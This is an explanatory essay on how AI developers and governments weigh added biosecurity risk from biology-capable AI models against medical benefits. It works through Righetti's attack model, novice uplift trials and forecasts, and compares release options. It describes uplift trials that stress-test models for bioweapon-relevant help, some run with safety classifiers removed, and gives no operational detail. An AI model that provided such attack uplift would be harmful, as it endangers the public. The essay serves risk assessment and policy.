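# Weighing misuse risk against benefit in dual-use AI: when is a rise in biosecurity risk acceptable?

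## What is being weighed, and who does the weighing?

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. Nuclear physics is the classic example, since it made both power stations and bombs possible. Artificial intelligence that can reason about biology is a newer one. Researchers use it to look for drugs and plan experiments, but someone who wanted to start an epidemic could ask the same system for help. The companies that build such systems and the governments that oversee them therefore have to decide how much more risk of a biological attack to accept in return for faster progress in medicine.

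A team designing a vaccine needs to know which features of a virus the human immune system recognises, because the vaccine has to present those features to it. Someone trying to cause harm with a virus would want the same knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. The overlap extends to skills. In a podcast from the research organisation RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes how AI agents that help plan and carry out laboratory work make science faster and easier to reproduce, but could also lower the barrier to dangerous experiments.

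As of late 2026, these abilities are no longer speculative. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that AI models trained on DNA sequences have composed complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a Californian laboratory says it has given a patient an AI-made virus to attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria. General-purpose chatbots score about as well as teams of top virologists on a hard test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

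### The terms

Misuse risk is the chance that someone deliberately uses a technology to cause harm, together with how large the harm would be. An example is the risk that a stalker uses a phone tracker to find a victim. Biosecurity risk is misuse risk from biological agents, such as a group releasing a pathogen on purpose. Biosafety risk comes from accidents, such as a technician catching an infection at the bench and taking it home. Biosecurity and biosafety risks call for different evidence because laboratories have accident records, however imperfect, while attackers make plans and change them when they meet obstacles.

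Some biosecurity risk exists whatever AI developers do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. Successful attacks are nonetheless very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the usual explanation that people who want to carry one out seldom have both the expertise and the resources. The baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the system being assessed, and the added risk is the risk with the system minus that baseline. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1% without any AI model and 1.2% with a new one. The baseline is 1% and the added risk is 0.2 percentage points. But if rival models already on the market have raised the chance to 1.15%, the new model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds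 beyond those models, is only 0.05 points. A developer may quote 0.05 and a critic 0.2 even if they agree on every fact about the model.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. In a trial that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* dates to 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little experience of biology a set of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help finished the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet, so on that measure the models available at the time gave no uplift. Uplift is only one part of added risk, because a person who does better at a laboratory task still needs a motive, materials and a good deal of luck to cause harm.

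The philosopher Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, counts five technical meanings of "risk" in common use, among them an unwanted event, its cause, and its probability. The meaning that matters most here is the statistical expectation, or expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over the outcomes.

$$E = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ in a year and $h_i$ is the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an outbreak that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, although most years would have no such deaths. Risk analysts call the size of the potential harm, regardless of its probability, the hazard. In an example from the National Academies, a place that suffers a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as a place that suffers one every 20 years, but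 a tenth of the risk. Much public argument about AI and biology concerns the hazard, which nearly everyone agrees is enormous. The harder disagreement is over $p_i$ and how much a given model changes it.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

Estimating these quantities is a separate job from deciding what to do about them. The standard statement of this distinction is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book. Congress had provided for the study after years of disputes over substances such as saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos. The committee defined risk assessment as using the factual base to describe the health effects of a hazard. It defined risk management as weighing policy alternatives in light of the assessment's results, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns.

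The committee divided assessment into four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a chemical causes a given health effect. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the probability of the effect, and exposure assessment works out how much exposure people get. Risk characterisation then describes the nature and size of the resulting risk, including the uncertainty. The steps carry over to an AI model only loosely. An assessor would ask whether the model's help could contribute to an attack, how far a given amount of help raises an attacker's chance of success, and how many people with bad intentions can reach the model, before combining the answers. The original steps do not account for an adversary, who, unlike a chemical, can look for another way in when a regulator blocks the first.

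Charles Haas, an engineer at Drexel University, brought the same framework to a 2014 symposium on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Haas complained that the debate had jumped straight to characterising the risk, with little attention to exposure or dose-response. He also wanted the risks of *not* doing the research to be weighed. In his view, even a good assessment could inform the decision but not determine it. He called the question of whether a risk is "acceptable" trans-scientific, meaning that science bears on it but cannot settle it, and said it belongs in the policy arena.

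Better data would not remove the problem. Even if every expert agreed that releasing a certain model would add 50 expected deaths a year from biological attack and bring a useful cancer drug to patients two years sooner, no further finding in biology or computer science would settle whether to release it. Someone would still have to make that judgment, and an acceptable risk is one that a decision-maker has judged may be taken, given the benefits and the alternatives.

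The division of labour is less clear than it sounds, though. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same symposium that even counting deaths involves choices. An assessor can count each death once, or count the years of life lost, which gives more weight to young victims, and can treat risks people took on voluntarily differently from risks imposed on them. The 1983 committee had similarly noted that where data run out, assessors choose among possible inferences, and policy can enter into that choice. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) went further, saying that facts often cannot be clearly separated from values, however sincerely people try.

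The split between risk assessor and risk manager is best treated as a rule about accountability. The assessor should state the assumptions behind the estimate, and the manager should not present a decision as a finding. The 1983 committee wanted the two tasks to be conceptually distinct but advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk and relocating staff would not produce more knowledge.

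For frontier AI models, one company often does both tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to outside customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside experts and government institutes contribute tests. The company still decides whether to go ahead, and it earns money if it does. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes U.S. safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary.

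### The options

People often put the question as whether AI in biology is worth the risk. No risk manager ever gets to decide that. The decisions actually open to a developer are narrower:

- Whether to train the model at all, or to pause partway. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though its account is mostly about models acting on their own and hardly about biology.
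- Whether to release it. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the same grounds.
- To whom. Trusted access means giving sensitive capabilities only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a biology model on these terms.
- With which safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or monitoring accounts for suspicious use.
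- Whether to publish the weights, the parameters that make the model work. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so it operates outside the developer's own safety systems, and no later change of mind will recall the copies.
- When to look at the decision again.

The last item gets less attention than it should. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind as a research preview in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. In October it released a stronger version that refuses more questions about biological risk. Publishing the weights is the only choice on the list that would mostly prevent a developer from adjusting access and refusals in this way.

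Governments also have options that no developer has. They can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or pay for earlier detection of outbreaks, both of which the Belfer Center recommends. These safeguards lower the risk from every model, including those whose developers take no precautions.

### Comparing one option with another

Fischhoff and colleagues argued in 1980 that acceptable-risk problems are decision problems, and that a decision is a choice between alternatives. No single number can therefore express the risk a society finds acceptable. A risk that is worth taking when the only alternative is to forgo a treatment may be foolish when there is a safer way to provide the same treatment. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) used the same reasoning against the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore regardless of benefit, since even a tiny risk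 is not worth taking if nobody gains from it.

A small example with made-up figures shows what goes wrong when the comparison is with not having the technology. The example generously assumes that benefit and expected harm can be measured in the same unit.

| Option | Benefit | Expected added harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to vetted laboratories | 80 | 5 | 75 |
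| Release to everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Set against no release, release to everyone passes easily, since 100 is more than 40. Set against the vetted release, it buys 20 more units of benefit for 35 more units of harm. The mistake can run the other way too. If release to everyone carried a harm of 140, someone asking whether the technology was worth having would say no, and would lose the 75 units available from the restricted version. (Subtracting one column from the other is itself a decision rule, and not the only candidate.)

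OpenAI's latest biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, is a real case with the same structure. The company published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports its main figures. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model at the time, but differs in how much it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use GPT-Rosalind-6, and they must have qualified people review its output before it informs an experiment. Any verdict on "the technology" would have to be the same for both products, even though their refusal rates and access rules differ.

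The published figures also use different baselines for risk and benefit. For the risk test, Infobae gives results for both GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra, which are the two options. The benefit figures, such as a medicinal chemistry score that rose from 28.9% to 49.6%, are relative to the previous Rosalind model. They are evidence of progress between generations, but they don't measure how much useful science the looser refusals made possible, which a risk manager would need to know to justify them.

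"No release" also belongs on the list, but its true value is seldom zero, because other models stay available and the diseases that the withheld model might have helped to treat persist. Fischhoff and colleagues found that the controlling factor in many of these decisions is how someone has defined the problem, including which options are on the list. For example, a company that considers only its own product launches would miss a DNA-screening law, even if that were the best option.

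### Why biology is the hard case

The benefits are large, and they reach people who will never know AI was involved. The Belfer Center notes that small-molecule drugs make up 90% of approved medicines, and that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012. A tool that slowed or reversed that decline would help patients nearly everywhere.

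The worst harms, by contrast, are rare but very large. For natural pandemics, Guerra cites about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19 and an estimated 50 to 100 million deaths from the 1918 influenza. The RAND study that Guerra led considers events at least ten times the size of COVID-19. If an event would kill 70 million people, raising its yearly probability by one in 100,000 adds 700 expected deaths a year. Nobody could observe a rise that small. Road deaths happen often enough for a regulator to count them before and after a new rule, but decades could pass without an event of this size, whether the decision to accept the added risk was wise or reckless.

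The risks and benefits are not independent, because the same knowledge contributes to both. Fischhoff remarked in 2014 that the expected benefits of gain-of-function research are themselves potential reductions in risk. Much the same is true of AI in biology. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, is meant to use frontier models to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines, so withholding a model could raise biosecurity risk as well as lower it. Both benefits and harms also depend on physical work. A drug candidate designed by AI must still pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, and a harmful design, as CSET observes, has no effect until someone produces it in the real world.

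## How much does an AI system add to the risk of a biological attack?

For an AI system to contribute to an epidemic, someone has to want to start one, turn the system's advice into laboratory work, avoid arrest, and release something that then spreads. Estimating the added risk requires judging how much the system changes each step. Developers' tests mostly measure what a model knows, which is relevant to only some of them.

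In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, models a single kind of attack, in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The model leaves out governments, larger groups and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests reading the results as something like a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems as capable as those he considers.

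### Six numbers multiplied together

The model is a single product:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to equip themselves. $L$ is the share of them who could do the laboratory work under good conditions, and $O$ is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti puts $E$ at 20% and $D$ at 2.5 million.

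Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others. The table gives the central values. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for a scenario with AI help, discussed below. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
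|---|---|---|---|
| People ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

(Righetti's own tables label the $O$ row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

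At baseline, 20% of the 150,000 biologists could do the laboratory work and 67% of those would get past the other obstacles, which leaves about 20,000. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, that makes six attacks per 1,000 years. The other two groups bring the total to about eight. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from an attack is about 0.16%. Righetti's computer simulation, which draws each number from a range instead of fixing it, gives 0.15% and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

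The AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial has found that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can do the laboratory work within three months from 1% to 11%. It also assumes that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory, and that nobody adds further safeguards. Righetti does not claim that any existing model does this. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise to 14,000.

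The difference is 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti converts this to money using the value of a statistical life, which policy analysts use to put a dollar value on small reductions in many people's risk of death. At the US government's figure of about $8.75 million, 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion a year. But Righetti's appendix also lists global values, and at the lowest of these, $1.3 million, the same deaths come to about $16 billion.

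### What drives the increase

In the scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the people who gain this ability are STEM graduates and other non-biologists, who Righetti thinks are much less likely to try than biologists. Even so, STEM graduates account for about 60% of the attacks in the table with AI help, whereas biologists account for nearly three-quarters at baseline.

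Some of the increase comes from assumptions that have little to do with what AI can do in a laboratory. Righetti assumes that more people will attempt an attack if they know it has become easier, and so doubles $R$ for everyone except the biologists. Without that doubling, the table's central values give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the rise depends on a guess about motivation. The guess is plausible, but one of Righetti's reviewers considered the same adjustment and decided it was too speculative, and two others raised the same point.

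The planning help, however, makes no visible difference to $O$, which is 26% in both columns. Righetti reasons that the few STEM graduates who succeed in the laboratory today must be unusually capable, and so are probably good at evading obstacles too. If AI brings more ordinary people to that stage, their lower ability roughly cancels the help they get with planning. Nobody has measured either effect, and there is no particular reason for them to be equal.

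The control group in Righetti's imagined trial has the internet and AI systems about as good as the best of 2023. The 12,000 deaths therefore represent the risk added by several years of progress across the whole industry, not by the release of one more model. If rival models already provide most of that help from AI, the next one adds much less risk.

### The ranges, and the reviewers

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) to read a draft and make their own estimates. The table compares the results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

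| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The medians are close, but this is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges that this could have anchored them. On several inputs, the reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap, which means at least one of them was wrong and too confident.

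Considered separately, the experts expected the scenario to add less risk than the pooled figures suggest. Their median estimate rose by 2,000 deaths a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, compared with Righetti's increase of 12,000. They thought AI would raise the number of capable people to about 350,000, roughly a third of Righetti's figure.

### Why the headline figures don't multiply

Righetti's figures for expected deaths don't match the inputs. A 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but Righetti reports 14,000.

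The figures differ because 2.5 million is a mean and the reported results are medians. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. On a lognormal distribution, the lopsided shape that Righetti mostly uses, the median of that range is 1 million, but a few very large epidemics pull the mean up to about 2.7 million. The simulation draws a value for each input and multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle result. In that result, the epidemic usually causes closer to 1 million deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to the published 2,000.

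This affects the decision, because expected harm is a mean. If Righetti's simulated results are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means about four times the medians, or roughly 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000 with AI help. The increase would then be around 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. These figures are rough and depend heavily on how likely the very worst epidemics are. But a risk manager who puts 12,000 into a cost-benefit calculation is using a figure based on medians where the calculation needs a mean, which is much higher.

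### What happened when researchers tested people

Researchers can test $L$ directly. By early 2025 there was some reason to think AI would raise it. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could benefit from that ability at a laboratory bench.

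For the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided novices, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The AI group had the internet as well as the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

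The four participants who finished with AI were 5.2% of their group, and the five who finished in the internet group were 6.6% of theirs. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from an advantage of about 10 percentage points for the internet group to one of about 7 points for the AI group. The trial is therefore evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's threshold of a 10-point rise, at least on these tasks.

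The trial doesn't rule out an effect of AI. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group mostly did better on less demanding measures, including 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

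Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping weakened between the second week and the eighth. Those who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some of the skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone do them.

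The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers provided a laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. But they also barred participants from studying outside the sessions, and the trial lasted only eight weeks. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last few weeks, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 generation. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

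The internet group's 6.6% is more than six times Righetti's 1% for STEM graduates. Part of the gap is surely due to the trial's easier tasks, and part may be due to persistence. Righetti assumes that only about a third of the people who would put a month into such a project would still be working on it after three months, whereas the trial's participants were paid by the hour and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. Still, someone who found the trial reassuring about AI should also consider whether it is evidence for a higher baseline.

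AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers from the company Scale AI and elsewhere, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The researchers report that novices with AI did substantially better than the internet-only group and outperformed some experts. Because participants answered questions and did no lab work, the study is much stronger evidence about whether a person could understand what to do than about whether they could do it.

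In a trial described in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. However, the groups were small, and a higher score for a written plan is not the same as a higher chance of carrying it out. Anthropic has also done hands-on laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues list among studies that had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

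Across these trials, uplift shrinks as the task gets more physical. Extrapolating from that would be risky, because all the laboratory evidence comes from beginners. Trained people can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In Righetti's table, doubling the biologists' success rate raises the chance of an epidemic by about three-quarters, even if beginners gain nothing. A trial of beginners could not detect the biologists' gain.

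### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can at least consider all the steps of an attack together. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified capabilities. One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models have since done.

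These figures are similar to Righetti's, but the institute's question covers epidemics with any human cause, including laboratory accidents, and sets the threshold at 100,000 deaths instead of 10,000. The two estimates are also not independent, because Righetti used the survey to help set several of the model's inputs and chose the superforecasters from among its respondents. Righetti is also a senior author of the Active Site trial. Because a small group of people has produced much of the public evidence, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

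Before seeing the trial's results, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both, and they expected a large effect where the main measure showed none. This question had a clear answer due within months, and there is less reason to trust the same kind of judgement about an event that has never happened.

Forecasters also doubt that laboratory skill is attackers' only obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned something, but people who compare answers tend to converge whether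 or not they are right.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that almost every number above rests on judgement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the published research and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative. An attacker must complete a long series of steps, and a study showing that AI helps with one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

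The history of bioterrorism also supports those who think AI adds little to the risk. According to figures that Righetti cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. No terrorist is known to have successfully used an infectious pathogen. Most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and those who do have easier ways to do it. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out the laboratory procedures involved, even with supervision.

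The Active Site trial supports this view more than many people expected. But two years after Peppin and colleagues wrote, it has become hard to argue that AI lacks the relevant knowledge, and sceptics have to rely more on the difficulty of laboratory work and on how few people want to carry out such an attack. Other experts told Righetti that laboratory talent varies widely and that some beginners learn quickly. Righetti also notes that much of the evidence about hard-to-teach skills comes from the 1980s and 1990s, before many procedures became simpler.

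The absence of past attacks is weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems. If the yearly chance of an epidemic of this kind were 0.02%, the bottom of Righetti's baseline range, then 50 years without one would be 99% likely. At 1.4%, the top of the range, it would still be about 49% likely. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one, though the two figures differ by a factor of 70. Sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated a large risk, but the record is compatible with a risk that most governments would want to reduce. Even Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is low enough that one would expect no such epidemic in 50 years.

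### Why the estimates stay so loose

The least reliable estimate is $R$, the share of people who would try. Righetti estimated it from past plots, other violence such as attempts to kill US presidents, and the number of people with extreme beliefs, then compared the results with the expert survey. For STEM graduates, the estimates ranged from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people per year. Righetti distrusts the highest survey answers because he thinks some respondents may have misread the question, and settles on 0.03. Public records also miss plots that police quietly foiled or people abandoned. For one well-known poison, they show about one US incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year had the intention.

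The inputs also affect one another. When Righetti raises only the laboratory success of STEM graduates to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness is raised, to one in a million, the figure stays below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier, and that makes people more willing to attempt one, a trial that measures only ability will miss much of the danger, and no experiment could ethically measure willingness.

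By most of the methods Righetti compared, historical data give an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from events so rare that analysts have almost no data on them. Righetti's reviewers were less certain about each later step in the chain from capability to deaths. Their ranges covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

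Engineers had similar trouble estimating the risk from nuclear reactors, which were better understood than AI systems are. For the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT broke accidents down into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the estimates. The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the reviewers reported that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bands were much too narrow. They blamed thin data, some questionable statistics, and the difficulty of accounting for a single cause that disables several parts at once. They still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

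Both halves of that verdict apply here. Breaking the problem into parts lets people see exactly where they disagree, as the dispute over doubling $R$ shows. But Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and Righetti has no comparable records for $R$ or $E$. Unlike pumps, people may also become more motivated to attack when an attack gets easier, and Righetti adjusts for such links between the inputs by judgement instead of building them into the simulation. For these reasons, the published 90% ranges, though wide, are probably too narrow.

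The most recent attempt to get a firm number from this kind of model is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), which tries to derive common minimum limits for AI companies from expected harm. For cybercrime, it starts from an estimated global cost of about $500 billion a year, though even that estimate has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological misuse, it gives no number because the evidence is "too thin to support a quantitative floor". Most existing tests cover the stages of an attack where information matters. The later, physical stages have the highest potential consequences, but there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with them.

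Some of these estimates could improve fairly soon. A larger laboratory trial with current models and trained participants would narrow the estimate of $L$, and tests of the defences that attackers would face could narrow the estimate of $O$. Righetti expects $R$ to remain the hardest to estimate, and thinks government agencies with access to private information have the best chance of estimating it.

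## Why are the benefits as hard to quantify as the risk?

Estimating how many lives a new AI model will save is difficult in much the same way as estimating how many deaths it will cause. The benefits look easier to count because we can observe medicines and patients' recoveries, and we don't have to guess what people are secretly planning.

At the 2014 symposium on gain-of-function research, Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville argued that nobody can quantify the benefits of fundamental research. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, he reasoned that breakthroughs often come by luck and take a long time to produce benefits, so scientists cannot specify them when the work begins. At the same meeting, Fischhoff said that such benefits are themselves reductions in risk and concluded that the same methods apply to assessing both, which in effect answers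 Atlas. For example, an analyst who is willing to estimate how many people a virus might kill can also estimate how many of them a vaccine would save.

Atlas is right that nobody can predict the benefits of a single discovery, but it may still be possible to estimate the total. An insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn down, although it has thousands of similar houses to learn from, while important discoveries are few and unlike one another. Nobody can foresee which finding an attacker will use either, so if unpredictability is a reason not to measure the benefits, it is also a reason not to measure the risks.

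### Would it have happened anyway, and thanks to what?

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, reports that its candidates took 12 to 18 months on average to reach the point where animal safety testing can begin, against 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, points out that the comparison is the company's own. In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that the usual time is about four and a half years, that working in China cuts roughly two years, and that adding AI brings it down to between nine and 12 months. On those figures, AI accounts for a little under half of the time saved, and working in China accounts for the rest.

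Benefits and risks are both hard to quantify partly because they have to be measured against what would have happened without the AI model. An attacker who would have succeeded with textbooks doesn't count toward the model's added risk. Likewise, if a patient's cure was coming anyway, the model's benefit is only the months by which it came sooner.

Even when AI clearly helped, someone has to decide how much credit each tool deserves. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and challenge one another's conclusions. Microsoft AI announced its results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist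 doctors with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The system's tests would also have cost an estimated third to half as much as the doctors' tests.

How much Microsoft's MAI-DxO software adds depends on the model it runs on, so it has no single "true" contribution. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases by itself, with a short prompt, so MAI-DxO added about four points. It added about 15 points with GPT-5.5 and about 22 with a weaker Google model. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to either OpenAI model.

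There are other reasons not to convert these percentages into lives saved. The doctors worked alone, on cases that would normally go to specialists or teams. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the exchanges were simulated in writing, and that when a patient's file had no answer to a question, the system supplying the information could make one up. Clinicians checked 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unchecked cases contained errors at the same rate, the reference diagnoses would be wrong about as often as the AI was, though the clinicians may have picked doubtful cases to check. Nobody measured whether patients did better, but Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital that could start to answer that.

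Drug developers also have trouble deciding how much credit AI deserves. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. Yet in September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug that came from a platform combining machine learning with laboratory experiments. The tracker's candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib's discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-discovered is also open to dispute.

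Righetti's risk model multiplies the steps of an attack together, so the whole result can be attributed to each necessary step. If a person needed both the AI model and a skilled friend to succeed, removing either one would prevent the attack, so each can be assigned 100% of the blame, and the shares add up to 200%. Shares of credit for a drug can also exceed 100%, so adding up the benefits that each toolmaker claims will overstate the total.

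### Waiting for the results

Developing a drug takes up to 15 years and $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* The AI-designed drugs now in trials therefore come from tools that are several years old. They are weak evidence about the models a risk manager must decide on today, much as the Active Site trial is weak evidence about models newer than mid-2025.

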